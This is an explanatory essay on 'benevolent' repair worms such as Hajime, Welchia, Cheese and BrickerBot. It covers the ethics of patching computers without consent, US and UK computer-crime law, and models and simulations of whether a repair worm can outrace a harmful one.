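The most thorough measurements are in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, for which Herwig, Harvey and colleagues followed the worm's update network from January to May 2018. By then most copies looked for updates once a day, at midnight UTC, so a correction released just after midnight would have taken almost a day to reach most of them. A new version of the core program soon replaced the old one on nearly every active copy. A host that started a new version of the scanning program stopped the old one, but many hosts kept sharing old versions with one another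 until the author next updated the core program.

The author used the channel to spread Hajime further as well as to maintain it. On 24 March 2018, an update added a way into routers made by MikroTik, using a method from leaked CIA documents. The average number of active copies rose from 42,674 in the last hour of that day to 71,026 in the first hour of the next. On 26 March, another update let Hajime survive restarts on the most common type of device, so both its protection and the author's access lasted longer.

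### How many devices Hajime reached

Published figures for Hajime differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *Hajime, the mysterious evolving botnet*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, gives the highest count of hosts.

| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Profetis | October 2016 | estimate from attacks on decoy devices | 130,000–185,000 |
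| Symantec | April 2017 | "modest" estimate of the network | tens of thousands |
| Securelist | April 2017 | all hosts seen during the study | 297,499 |
| Herwig and colleagues | early 2018 | copies active in a 20-minute period | about 40,000 |
| Herwig and colleagues | May 2018 | highest number in a 20-minute period | 95,746 |

The 2016 estimate assumes that a device could make at most 2 million attempts a day, so the number would be higher if devices were slower. Securelist's figure may include hosts that were not infected at the same time. The 2018 counts are the best guide to how many copies the author could reach at any moment, though they leave out copies that did not answer.

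### Who holds the key

Symantec had little doubt that the "white hat" message came from Hajime's real author, but it was less sure that the author could be trusted. It warned that the devices could become a massive attack network if the author's intentions changed. Herwig and colleagues similarly noted that the updates spread fast enough that they would have allowed a large, closely coordinated attack. On 2 April 2018 the author sent out a version of Archimedes' remark about moving the world with a lever, which may have been a joke but gave little reassurance about the author's intentions.

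A valid signature shows that the sender had the private key, but it doesn't identify the sender. For example, the update that shut down the Mozi worm was validly signed, and WeLiveSecurity suggests that either Mozi's creators sent it or the Chinese police made them cooperate. According to The Record, China had arrested the creators in 2021, two years before the shutdown. The copies would also have accepted a harmful order signed with the same key.

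If Hajime's author died or lost the key, the copies would go on spreading with the last instructions they had received, as Mozi's did. Herwig and colleagues considered how outsiders might shut down Hajime's channel and found no satisfactory way. Blocking its search terms in BitTorrent's directory would let Hajime disrupt other people's files by switching to the search terms for those files. Blocking the addresses of infected devices would also cut off innocent people who shared those addresses.

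### Feared harm and documented harm

Nobody seems to have documented an attack or a serious breakdown caused by Wifatch or Hajime. Symantec saw no malicious use of Wifatch, and Herwig and colleagues wrote that Hajime had launched no attacks. Both worms have a much better record than Welchia, even though they had far more time to cause harm.

Both worms may still have caused some harm. A security recorder that restarts every week misses whatever happens while it is starting up. According to Securelist, internet providers use two of the ports that Hajime blocked, 7547 and 5555, to manage customers' modems. Blocking them could have stopped a provider from installing a genuine fix. Both worms also used their hosts' connections to look for more devices. An owner with a slow or faulty router would have had little reason to suspect a worm, and Hajime made itself harder to notice by hiding its files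 and running under the name of the ordinary Telnet program.

What became of Wifatch is unclear. Symantec was already writing about it in the past tense in 2017, and said that worms of this kind usually do not last long because restarting a device undoes their work. Hajime has lasted longer. OffSeq's *Hajime Linux IoT botnet's P2P nodes (activity since Jan 2020)*, a threat listing with a machine-written summary, is weak evidence that it was still active in 2020. Mohammed and colleagues provide better evidence. They cite an eight-month comparison of Hajime and Mozi and date its Mozi figures to 2022, so Hajime was probably still running then. There seems to be no public count of its copies for 2026, and nobody has identified its author or established whether that person still has the key.

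## Repairing a computer without its owner's consent

Neither Wifatch's author nor Hajime's asked the owners of the routers and cameras for permission. If a repair works and nothing breaks, it isn't obvious what those owners could object to.

The argument from consent is that the owner should decide whether a computer is repaired. A repair changes the machine and may restart it. Whether that is worth the risk depends on what the computer is doing, and usually only the owner knows. A restart at three in the morning hardly matters on a home PC, but it may ruin a calculation that has been running for a week. A worm's author takes the decision away from the owner by not asking, even when the payload is useful.

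*Packet anonymity is the problem?*, an April 2004 message to a network operators' mailing list, argues against ever letting anyone patch even an ordinary desktop PC without permission, because sometimes the owner can't risk losing the use of it. Many Americans were in that position for the four days after the message, until they had filed their tax returns. The message also points out that internet providers don't like to install new software on all their routers without testing it, even when it comes from the manufacturer.

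Suppose a patch breaks one computer in 1,000. An owner with one computer may well accept that risk. A worm that installs the patch on 100,000 computers will break about 100 of them, and its author can't exempt the most important computers.

### Schneier's version

The best-known argument against such repairs is in *Benevolent Worms* by the cryptographer Schneier (2003), which updates an essay he wrote with Elizabeth Zwicky in 2000. Schneier objects that a worm forces patches on people. He writes that patching other people's machines without annoying them is good, but patching them without their consent is not. He grants that the idea is tempting, because getting people to install patches takes negotiation and pleading, and a worm turns this social problem into "a fun technical problem".

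He then lists the requirements for good software distribution, which are that people can choose the options they want, the installation adapts to the computer, and people can easily stop it, undo it, and find out what is installed where. Meeting these requirements makes a worm worse at spreading. A worm that waits for the owner to answer spreads more slowly, code for many kinds of computer makes it bigger, and every owner who uninstalls it removes a copy that could have spread further.

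This engineering argument is stronger than the moral one, which Schneier mostly asserts. He also calls viral spreading "inherently bad", whatever the payload. Objections about consent don't justify a claim that broad, because a company that owns every computer on its network can consent for all of them. *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense* says that patching computers without their owners' knowledge raises legal and ethical questions, but that such defenses might suit a network belonging to one company or government agency.

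The distinction came up again in February 2008, when Schneier reprinted the argument in a blog post also titled *Benevolent Worms* to criticize Microsoft research on spreading updates from computer to computer. Several readers replied that the research was about distributing information efficiently, not entering computers uninvited. Another reader, Rohan Verghese, thought a worm was a bad idea only on computers that its author did not own or control.

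Even with the owner's consent, the worm has to stay on that owner's computers. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) considers a worm that may attack only a certain range of private addresses. Many organizations use the same private addresses internally, so an infected laptop could carry the worm into another organization's network, where it would keep spreading if the addresses were in the permitted range.

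Schneier recommends automatic updates for home users who can't look after their own computers. He expects these updates to break a system occasionally and somebody to misuse them eventually. As with Welchia, the owner doesn't approve each patch, but can find out who sends the updates and can usually switch them off. This is fairly weak consent, since many people never look at the setting, but it is more than the owners of computers infected by Welchia gave.

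Brad Templeton, another commenter on the 2008 post, suggested a "red flag" worm that would only warn the owner and point to the official patch, leaving the owner to decide whether to install it. He admitted that this met most of the practical objections but not the principled ones. The worm must already be running on the computer to display its warning, and the owner has not consented to that.

### The danger to other people

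The most serious objection to the consent argument is that an infected computer attacks other computers, whose owners haven't consented either. The infected computer's owner may refuse a repair, or more often neglect to make one, but that isn't enough to settle whether someone else may repair it.

One of Schneier's commenters, Dave C, compared a vulnerable server to a fire, arguing that nobody has a right to start a fire and keep the fire department away, even if the fire is their own. He also considered a milder comparison to a pile of old tires in a front yard, which an American local government can remove only after several citations and a lawsuit. He thought this was too much procedure for unpatched computers, because there are so many and each one is a minor problem. He thought cutting off the owner's internet connection was too harsh, and considered involuntary patching a reasonable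 balance.

The people under attack are individuals, so the reply that groups don't have rights misses the point. A commenter called Paul had a better answer. He had once let Microsoft patch his computer, and it took him two days to rebuild the system. Another commenter, Bob, kept an old iMac on an outdated version of its operating system because he was trying to reproduce how some old software behaved. Both examples show that an owner can have good reasons to refuse a patch, but not that the refusal should always be respected.

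The fire comparison also leaves out who is acting. A fire department answers to a public authority, goes to a known address and can see when the fire is out, whereas a worm's author usually answers to nobody and can't see the computers the worm enters. Even if the danger justifies overriding the owner, it doesn't follow that any stranger may do it. A repair worm can itself endanger third parties, as Welchia did.

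Compulsory vaccination is a closer comparison, since it imposes a small risk on one person partly to protect others. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a state law that let local health boards require vaccination against smallpox. Henning Jacobson, who refused, had to pay a $5 fine, but the law did not let officials vaccinate him by force. The Court indicated that the rule should not apply to an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous. The owner of a computer that Welchia patched had none of the protections Jacobson had: a legislature that had authorized the measure, a health board that applied it, a vaccine with a long record, and a court that could hear his objections.

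The weakened virus in oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and immunize some of them without their consent. Health authorities accepted this after large trials. But where few people are immune, the vaccine virus has sometimes regained the ability to cause paralysis and started outbreaks. The comparison with vaccination therefore supports a legal duty to patch, or action by an accountable public body, much better than it supports a worm released by a private party.

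In 2003, Welchia got into the Navy's network, which Blaster never entered. This contradicts another commenter's argument that a repair worm can enter only the computers that a harmful worm would have entered anyway, and so at worst makes no difference.

Even people who know the objections to well-intentioned worms can be tempted by them in an emergency. In July 2001, as the Code Red worm was spreading through Microsoft web servers, Ryan, a contributor to the security mailing list Bugtraq, went through his usual objections but wrote that, for the first time, he was willing to entertain the idea. He didn't know what else could fix a problem of that scale. He expected that people would never agree on how to do it, so the decision would fall to either a government or "some hacker who is willing to take one for the team". He wasn't comfortable with either.

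### When asking is dangerous

People who want to patch computers without asking usually argue that asking is slow and that owners ignore them. In *"Good" Worms and Human Rights*, computer scientist John Aycock and legal scholar Alana Maurushat described a case with a better excuse for not asking. Researchers regularly test which websites a government blocks, and anyone who runs such a test inside the country may get into legal trouble. Aycock and Maurushat suggested a worm that would run the tests from many computers, so that no one person would be responsible for them.

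*The benevolent health worm* (Maurushat, 2008) extends the idea to a worm that would spread censored public health information. It compares how Western ethics based on human rights and Confucian ethics based on duty would judge such a worm.

The worm's author can't ask for volunteers, because the police could use a list of them to find suspects. The purpose is also more important than saving an administrator some work. But the worm shifts the danger to people who don't know about it. An owner whose computer has been requesting forbidden pages may have to convince the police that a worm was responsible. That might be a good defense if the worm were famous, and it might even give real dissidents some cover, but only if the police cared whether a worm or a person had requested the pages. Consent seems to matter more in this case, because the owner risks prison rather than a crashed PC.

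### Max Butler's program

In 1998 Max Butler, a security consultant in Berkeley, California, and former FBI informant, released a worm that repaired the computers it entered. It got in through a hole in BIND, the software that many of the internet's name servers used to translate names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

According to *Eighteen months for 'White Hat' Hacker* (Poulsen, 2001), a hacker group called ADM had published a program that could spread through this hole automatically. Butler's version closed the hole as it spread, which kept other intruders out. Over a few days it went through hundreds of computers belonging to the military and its contractors. It also left a secret back door on every system, a feature retained from the ADM program.

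Poulsen dates the release to June 1998, but Berkeley Lab (2000), which traced some of the attacks, puts them in May. According to the lab, its researcher Vern Paxson was monitoring traffic there and on part of the nearby university campus when somebody attacked 13 university computers with an unfamiliar tool. The next day, someone working through a US Air Force computer attacked nine of the lab's machines. Staff took these offline, and the attack did no significant harm. The intruder also used university machines to attack other sites.

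Then Paxson received an anonymous email from the intruder, who said the aim was to demonstrate that the internet was vulnerable, not to do damage. In court three years later, Butler gave a different reason, saying he had felt he was in a race to close the holes before "people with more malicious intentions could use them". The two motives are compatible, but neither explains the back door, and Butler didn't address it in court. He may have left it in because he was in a hurry and working from someone else's code, or he may have wanted to return.

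In March 2000 a grand jury indicted Butler on 15 counts. The charges covered the break-ins and also possessing the passwords of 477 customers of an internet provider with intent to defraud, according to Reuters' *Ex-FBI Computer Informant Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2000). He admitted only one count, of unauthorized access that recklessly caused damage, so the others never went to trial. In May 2001 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered $60,000 in restitution.

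Butler later went back to prison for a fraud involving nearly two million stolen card numbers. This doesn't prove that he was lying about 1998, but it does show the risk to the owners, who had no say in who could get into their computers and no way of judging him. An administrator who found the BIND hole already closed might even have concluded that the computer was safe.

### Cheese, Code Green, CRclean and anti-Santy

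Another worm, Lion, spread through a hole in BIND in 2001. Computerworld's *New worm tries fix infected Linux systems* reports that it stole passwords, installed hidden hacking tools and left infected computers open to attack through port 10008. In mid-May, a repair worm called Cheese began looking for computers with that port open.

*Cheese Worm* (HyunWoo Lee, 2001), a message from South Korea's computer emergency team, reports that Cheese appeared around 14 May and deleted the entries in a settings file that started Lion's back doors. An unknown person wrote in a note in the code that "it was written to try and do some good". According to *Cheese the Friendly Worm On the Loose* (Hall, 2001), the worm then used the computer it had just cleaned to scan for others infected by Lion.

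The owner's right to refuse looks about as weak here as it ever does, because the computers had already been taken over and the back door was no use to their owners. But deleting a few lines in a settings file doesn't recover stolen passwords, remove hidden tools or close the hole in BIND. It also removes one of the clearest signs of a break-in, so an owner might have found out later, or never. Other people did notice the program. In the exchange that Lee was answering, Joerg Weber complained that his firewall logs "went insane last night" with connection attempts.

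Two programs aimed at Code Red followed that September. ZDNet's *Automatic patching* reports that Herbert HexXer posted the code for Code Green to Bugtraq on 1 September 2001, for anyone who wanted to assemble and use it. The program was supposed to fix web servers infected with Code Red. HexXer refused responsibility for any damage and told readers to understand the code before playing with it. Markus Kern deliberately broke the code for a similar program, CRclean, before posting it.

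ZDNet introduced Code Green and CRclean with the remark that involuntary patching was "already happening". That was true of Cheese but probably not of these two programs, since there is no good evidence that either ever spread. Weaver and Ellis list Code Green among worms that had been written, and Welchia and anti-Santy among those that had been released. Despite HexXer's disclaimer, anyone who downloaded working code could have released it, and the owners of infected servers would have had no more say than if HexXer had done it himself.

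CRclean was designed to wait until an infected computer attacked its host and then enter the attacker, so it didn't have to scan for targets. This resembles self-defense, and it limits the program to computers that are certainly doing harm. But the owner of the attacking computer is usually another victim, and a host that can recognize the attack can normally block it without changing anything on someone else's machine.

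In December 2004, a worm called Santy used Google to find websites running phpBB, a program for discussion forums, and defaced them. Around the end of the month, an unknown author released anti-Santy, which also found forums through search engines but tried to close the security hole Santy used. It left a notice on the site advising the owner to upgrade. The notice was honest and made clear that owners had more to do, but it appeared only after the worm had changed the site. There seems to be no reliable count of the sites it repaired or broke.

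### BrickerBot, without the copying

BrickerBot changed devices without their owners' consent but did not copy itself onto them, which helps to separate the effects of the two. The security company Radware described it in April 2017. Like Mirai, BrickerBot logged in to cameras and routers with default passwords, but it then overwrote their storage and cut their connections. Many needed their software reinstalled or had to be replaced. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, presented this as a way to protect the internet from insecure devices.

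Most accounts say that BrickerBot did not copy itself to the devices it disabled. The attacks came from other machines controlled by its author, Janit0r, and a disabled router couldn't spread the program. Janit0r could therefore have stopped the attacks at any time without having to track down copies. At the end of 2017, Janit0r claimed to have disabled more than 10 million devices, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

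BrickerBot's author, Janit0r, solved the copying problem but still did something to owners that almost all of them would have refused. BrickerBot is also a hard case for anyone who thinks that danger to third parties is enough to override an owner, because the devices were dangerous to others and disabling them removed the danger. If disabling them was still unacceptable, somebody has to weigh the harm to the owner against the harm prevented, and Janit0r couldn't know whether a given camera was being used to watch a parking lot or a patient.

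### Intention in American law

When Welchia appeared, SANS's *NewsBites* (2003) noted the conventional view that good worms are a bad idea because they are illegal. Schneier added in an editor's note that this was not the only reason. He was right to separate the legality of such worms from the other objections to them, but the law's treatment of intention bears on both.

Morris was convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorization and, by doing so, cause damage or prevent others from using them, with losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued that "intentionally" had to apply to the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed in 1991, because Congress had required intent for both in other parts of the law but not in this one. Morris was guilty because he had meant to enter the computers,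 even though he had not meant to slow them down.

Morris also argued that he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so he had only gone beyond the access he was allowed. The court replied that he had used the mail program and finger to get into other computers, which was nothing like their intended functions. It added that the worm was designed to reach computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

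Congress has rewritten this part of the law several times since. It now contains three offenses that depend on the person's attitude to the damage:

| Access | Damage | Usual maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| knowingly sending a program or command | intentional | 10 years |
| intentional and unauthorized | reckless | 5 years |
| intentional and unauthorized | any damage and loss that results | 1 year |

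The longer prison terms apply only if the harm is serious enough. The Justice Department's *U.S. v. David Bukoski* (2019), a filing in an unrelated case about attacks on websites, relies on the offense of intentional damage and cites losses of $5,000 or more and damage to at least ten computers in a year. Butler pleaded guilty to causing damage recklessly. The Morris rule still applies to the least serious offense, so good intentions may now reduce the charge but don't make the act legal.

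A worm that repairs a system perfectly can still cause a loss under the law, which includes the owner's reasonable costs of investigating and restoring the system. An administrator who finds that a stranger has patched a server still has to check what else the stranger did. At Butler's sentencing, his lawyer argued that the Air Force and other victims had calculated their losses improperly, but the judge rejected the argument.

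In May 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, which it defined to include correcting security flaws. The policy covers only work designed to avoid harming individuals or the public. Someone who releases a worm they can't stop would have trouble meeting that condition.

### Britain, and computers abroad

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorized if they have no right to control such access and lack the consent of someone who does. Section 1 makes it an offense to knowingly use a computer to gain unauthorized access. The offense doesn't require damage or an intent to access any particular computer, so it can apply to a worm whose author couldn't list the computers it would infect. The maximum sentence is two years.

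Section 3 covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or is reckless about whether they will impair it. Even temporary impairment counts, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Parliament originally required intent and later added recklessness. A careful author whose worm broke nothing might avoid section 3 but would still have committed the section 1 offense. Each of the American offenses in the table requires damage.

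When a worm crosses a border, usually both the law of the author's country and the law of the place where the computer is apply, although Weaver and Ellis write that only the second does. The British Act can cover an author in Britain who enters a computer abroad, or one abroad who enters a computer in Britain. The American law extends to foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. One release can therefore break the laws of many countries, and the author may not know which ones until the copies arrive.

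A government's permission doesn't solve the problem of consent, since one country can't consent on behalf of computer owners in another. Weaver and Ellis warn that if an authorized worm did enough damage in another country, that country might treat it as an act of war. No known repair worm has come close to doing that much damage. Courts have approved in advance some clean-ups of infected computers that didn't use self-copying programs, but courts' authority has territorial limits too.

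In practice, the police first have to find the author. Morris and Butler were living in the United States when American investigators identified them, but it is still not known who wrote Cheese, Welchia or Hajime.

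## Whether a repair worm can overtake a harmful one

Even if the owners of every vulnerable computer agreed to let a repair worm in, one released during an outbreak would still have to reach their computers before the harmful worm, which would have a head start.

### Two equally fast worms

Assume that both worms scan at random, enter through the same vulnerability and close it behind them, so neither can enter a host the other already holds. Let *B* be the number of hosts running the harmful worm, *W* the number running the repair worm, *S* the number still open and *N* the total. The rate *r* is how fast one copy would find new hosts if all of them were open. Then

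d*B*/d*t* = *rBS*/*N*

d*W*/d*t* = *rWS*/*N*

Dividing the first equation by *B* and the second by *W* leaves *rS*/*N* on the right of both. The two worms therefore always grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio *B*/*W* never changes. This rate falls as open hosts run out.

If a repair worm starts from one host when the harmful worm already has 30, the ratio stays at 30 to 1. Out of 300,000 vulnerable hosts, the repair worm ends with 1/31, which is about 9,700 or 3.2%.

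In 2006, Weaver and Ellis simulated a repair worm released after a harmful one, with each copy sending 200 scans a second across the internet's 4.3 billion addresses. At that rate a worm doubles about every 50 seconds at first and spreads from one host to 30 in about four minutes, so defenders would have only that long to detect it and release a repair worm. In the median of 100 runs, the repair worm saved less than 3% of the hosts. When it started later, with 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the hosts already infected, it made almost no difference.

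The repair worm's median share is 2.3%, below the average of 3.2%, because chance matters when a worm starts with only one copy. Each newly infected host goes to one worm or the other with odds set by how many copies each has. In a large network, the probability that the repair worm ends with more than a share *x* of the hosts is then (1 − *x*)³⁰, so about one run in twenty would save more than 9.5% of them.

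If both worms start together, Weaver and Ellis expect the repair worm to save half the hosts on average, but whoever releases it could not count on that. When each worm starts from a single host, the probability of saving more than a fraction *x* of the hosts is 1 − *x*, so saving 5% is as likely as saving 95%.

A quick release also depends on automatic detection. According to Weaver and Ellis, the best detectors reported at the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day. If such a detector triggered a repair worm directly, it would release one about once a day when no harmful worm was spreading.

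### More speed, or more starting points

If the repair worm is *k* times as fast as the harmful one, the same algebra gives

*W*/*W*₀ = (*B*/*B*₀)^*k*,

where *W*₀ and *B*₀ are the numbers of copies when the repair worm starts. For a repair worm starting from one host, this works out as follows:

| Hosts already infected | Share saved at equal speed | Speed needed to save half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 1.4 times |
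| 300 | 0.3% | 1.9 times |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 3 times |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 7.4 times |

Weaver and Ellis argue that the repair worm's author can't rely on having even a 40% advantage, because the harmful worm's author can use the same techniques. Faster scanning also creates more traffic. If 300,000 hosts each send 200 scans a second, they send 60 million scans a second in total, whichever worm they are running.

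A list of known vulnerable computers also helps, because it gives the repair worm many copies almost immediately. If the repair worm reaches all 1,000 computers on such a list while the harmful worm still has 30 hosts, it ends with 97% of the total. If reaching them takes two minutes, the harmful worm has grown to about 160 hosts by then, and the repair worm ends with about 86%.

This is a large improvement on 3.2%, and it adds little scanning during the outbreak. But somebody has to compile the list in advance and keep it current, and an attacker with a similar list would cancel the advantage. A commenter on a 2005 post by Schneier pointed out that a harmful worm could also use the defenders' list to find targets faster.

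Starting from many places has the same effect as a list, because only the ratio of copies matters. *White-Hat Worm to Fight Malware and Its Evaluation by Agent-Oriented Petri Nets* (Yamaguchi, 2020) reports simulations that can be used to check this. They modeled Mirai and Hajime on a grid of 25 devices, with one device infected by Mirai at the start. Without Hajime, and with the longest delay before infected devices restarted, Mirai held an average of 92.7% of the devices after 1,000 steps. The last column below divides that 92.7% between the two worms in their starting ratio.

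| Devices starting with Hajime | Mirai's share in the simulation | Mirai's share from the starting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 23.2% |

The agreement is surprisingly good for such a small network, in which devices restart and copies don't scan at random.

### Taking over infected hosts

A repair worm that can enter hosts the harmful worm already holds is in a much better position. If it enters them as easily as open hosts, the equations become

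d*B*/d*t* = *rB*(*S* − *W*)/*N*

d*W*/d*t* = *rW*(*S* + *B*)/*N*

Now the repair worm eventually gets every host, even if it starts from a single copy, but it doesn't prevent the outbreak. In the example with 30 infected hosts, the harmful worm still grows for about 13 minutes and peaks at 70% of the hosts, or 209,000. It holds more than a tenth of them for about nine minutes, which is long enough to steal passwords or delete files.

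In *Worm vs. Worm*, Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) proposed building a repair worm from the harmful one to disinfect the hosts the original had infected. They evaluated the method on Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, and simulated several ways of spreading the repair worm and their effects on the network as a whole. They found that the method could be effective but also discussed important limitations.

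Taking over a host that is already infected is often harder than infecting a vulnerable one. Weaver and Ellis note that some attacks leave the exploited program unable to accept a second attack, even if the worm installs no patch. Their examples are Slammer and, on Windows 2000, Blaster. A repair worm made from Slammer would therefore have trouble entering a host already running Slammer. Its author would need a second vulnerability, a flaw in the harmful worm, or an opponent who didn't care about losing hosts.

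Yamaguchi tested how much this ability matters. He modified Hajime to make a repair worm, which he calls a white-hat worm. It can take over devices from Mirai, and each copy deletes itself at the end of its lifespan. Each simulation began with Mirai on 12 of the 25 devices and the repair worm on five. The table gives the average shares after 1,000 steps when devices restarted after a seven-step delay.

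| Ability to take over Mirai's devices | Lifespan of 3 steps: Mirai / repair worm | Lifespan of 5 steps: Mirai / repair worm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.5% / 0.0% | 90.4% / 3.5% |
| 25% | 37.3% / 25.9% | 0.3% / 69.6% |
| 50% | 1.6% / 39.4% | 0.0% / 69.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% / 38.7% | 0.0% / 69.9% |

A repair worm that couldn't take over devices lost badly to Mirai, because its copies expired and Mirai's didn't. When its copies lasted five steps, a repair worm with even a weak ability to take over devices won, but it then occupied about 70% of them.

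Both worms nearly disappeared when devices restarted after 11 steps instead of seven and the repair worm had a lifespan of three steps and full ability to take over devices. Mirai held 0.6% of devices and the repair worm held 2.9%. In the model, once the repair worm is deleted, a device stays immune until it next restarts, so a slower restart protects it for longer. The result depends on a near-perfect ability to take over devices. When that ability was 50%, Mirai kept about a third of them. Results for 36 devices were broadly similar. The model does not include network traffic, so it can't be used to estimate how much the winning worm would burden the network.

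### A test on virtual devices

In *Implementation of White-Hat Worms Using Mirai Source Code* (2024), Yamamoto, Fukushima and Yamaguchi ran two working worms on an isolated network of virtual devices instead of simulating the worms' rules. Each worm started on one device. The researchers tried nine combinations of scanning speed and lifespan for the repair worm, first with ten devices and then with 30.

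With ten devices, the repair worm eliminated the harmful one in four of the nine combinations, taking between 170 and 500 seconds. It never succeeded when its copies had a lifespan of 60 seconds. When a copy expired, its device became vulnerable again and the harmful worm could return. The researchers concluded that the repair worm had to infect at least 80% of the devices and hold them for at least 300 seconds.

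That threshold is a rough guide at best. With 30 devices, the fastest scanning failed at every lifespan, although it had succeeded soonest with 10. The article also lists some settings for 30 devices as both succeeding and failing. Chance probably explains part of this, since each worm began with a single copy.

The researchers write that they had not studied how the repair worm's traffic would affect a network, and that it might make a large one less stable. Traffic from Welchia, an earlier repair worm, had already disrupted large networks.

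### Release before an attack

If the repair worm starts before any harmful worm exists, it has nothing to overtake. With 300,000 vulnerable hosts and 200 scans a second, it reaches 99% of them in about 21 minutes, but it causes the same flood of scanning as an outbreak would.

The minimum amount of traffic doesn't depend on how fast a worm spreads. If a worm sends an average of *m* random scans to each address, it misses a share e^(−*m*) of the addresses. To miss only 1%, *m* must be 4.6, which means about 20 billion scans across the internet, or 66,000 for every vulnerable host. A slow worm spreads these scans over a longer time, but it still needs them unless it stops choosing targets at random. When a repair worm races a harmful one, the two together need the same number of scans, and copies that keep scanning afterwards add to the total.

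Weaver and Ellis add that the repair may do more damage than the worm it is meant to prevent. If installing the patch requires a restart, and the harmful worm would have left the computer stable, the owner of a critical machine may be better off with the harmful worm.

Yamaguchi's later designs keep a repair worm permanently in the network, so it is already there when an attack begins. *On Resident Strategy for White-Hat Botnet in Botnet Defense System* describes a lower limit on the number of copies, so they don't die out, and an upper limit, so they don't fill the network. In simulations, this design used about half as many copies as the earlier one to deal with repeated attacks. The upper limit serves the same purpose as the target size of the PARC worms.

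*Immune-Based Botnet Defense System* (Yamaguchi, 2025) describes a defense that uses two kinds of repair worm. "Phagocyte" worms stay in the network and remove harmful copies as soon as they appear. If the phagocytes can't get into an infected device, "antibody" worms enter it and change its vulnerabilities so that the phagocytes can. When the same attacker returns, the system sends more antibody worms. Yamaguchi reports success in simulations and with a prototype.

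Opening a device to the phagocytes is risky because something else might get in the same way. The permanent copies also use the devices' resources even when there is no attack. Yamaguchi acknowledges this resource use in *Botnet Defense System* and assigns part of the system to plan how many copies to use.

### Faster routes for the cure

Dedicated servers can distribute patches instead of having them spread from host to host. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (2005), Vojnovic and Ganesh studied a network of such servers that pass an alert to one another and supply patches to the computers around them. They found that the final number of infected hosts grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the worm's infection rate to the patching rate.

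In a simple version with the earlier numbers, patching begins when 30 of the 300,000 hosts are infected, and infected hosts stay infected. Doubling the average wait for a patch from six minutes to 12 then raises the worm's final total from about 4,200 hosts to about 69,000. Adding servers is much less of a problem, since the patching rate needed to keep infections below a chosen limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of servers. Vojnovic and Ganesh thought automatic patching was feasible if something kept the worm's scanning rate within reasonable limits.

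A honeypot is a decoy computer that waits for attackers. In *Disabling Worms With Honeypots*, Provos simulated honeypots that repair any infected computer that contacts them. The simulation had 360,000 vulnerable machines, 150 of them infected at the start, and each copy of the worm sent 50 probes a second. After an hour, the worm had infected every vulnerable machine, so honeypots that started then were too late. About 262,000 honeypots could stop the worm if they started after 20 minutes.

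An infected machine would then contact a honeypot about every five and a half minutes. At first it would find a new victim slightly more often than that, so the outbreak would keep growing for a while before shrinking. This method adds no scanning traffic, because the honeypots respond only to machines that contact them. It changes other people's computers without permission, but only computers that are already attacking.

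In 2005, Goldenberg, Shavitt and colleagues, in *Distributive immunization of networks against viruses using the 'honey pot' architecture*, proposed giving the cure links that the virus could not use. They modeled a virus spreading by email. When the virus and the cure shared the same links, a head start of one step let the virus take the whole network. With a private network connecting all the honeypots, the cure could start from many places at once:

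1. The virus spreads until it reaches one of *f* honeypots. By then it has infected about *N*/*f* computers.
2. That honeypot produces a cure and alerts the others, so the cure starts spreading from *f* places.
3. Both the virus and the cure then grow by a factor *α* at each step. The ratio of infected to immunized computers approaches (*α* − 1)*N*/*f*².

If honeypots are a fixed fraction *β* of the network, the ratio is (*α* − 1)/(*β*²*N*), so a larger network is better protected. A news article that Schneier quoted reported simulations in which 0.4% of computers are honeypots. The virus would reach 5% of a network of 50,000 computers but only 0.001% of a network of 200 million. This fits the formula, because the second network is 4,000 times as large and 5% divided by 4,000 is about 0.001%.

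However, the larger network would need 800,000 honeypots, and somebody would have to run them. A critic quoted by BioEd Online made this point and warned that virus writers might "attack the parallel network itself". An attacker who got in could use the fastest route in the system.

It is also doubtful that the proposal describes a repair worm. Eran Shir, one of its four authors, replied under Schneier's post that they wanted to distribute only a small data file for recognizing the virus, not a worm or a patch. Weaver, commenting there a year before his article with Ellis, had guessed that the scheme relied on consent. He thought that outracing a worm practically required a consensual mechanism, because such mechanisms are faster.

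### What asking and checking cost

Precautions can slow a repair worm down, and a slower worm reaches far fewer hosts. If both worms start from one host and the repair worm spreads half as fast, it ends with roughly the square root of the harmful worm's total, or about 550 hosts out of 300,000.

*Ethics in rotten apples* (Bonacina, Echegoyen and colleagues, 2023) models a repair worm that enters a device, stays dormant at first and urges the owner to update. If the owner hasn't updated after a while, the worm becomes active, spreads to other devices and installs the update itself. It can also enter devices that the harmful worm has infected, and both worms spread at the same rate.

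When every device could reach every other, the harmful worm almost disappeared over a wide range of settings. On a more uneven network, where the number of links per device followed a power law, more than 20% of the devices were still infected after the repair worm had died out. The power law's exponent was 10, much higher than the 2 to 3 common in models of the internet. If that isn't a misprint, many devices may have had too few links for the repair worm to reach them, so the 20% may not apply to real networks.

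When owners responded slowly, the harmful worm could at some point control nearly the whole network, even if it later lost it. Bonacina and colleagues concluded that either the owner or the repair worm has to act very fast, so the repair worm can't keep asking the owner for long.

Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity proposed a different precaution, confining the repair worms he called nematodes to computers they were allowed to enter. Weaver and Ellis describe three ways to do this. A computer could carry a token that permits entry, the worm could query an authorization server before each attack, or each copy of the worm could carry a map of permitted moves.

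Whether the map allows a copy to attack an address depends on where the copy is. For example, a copy would be allowed to attack addresses in a private range only if it was already inside that range.

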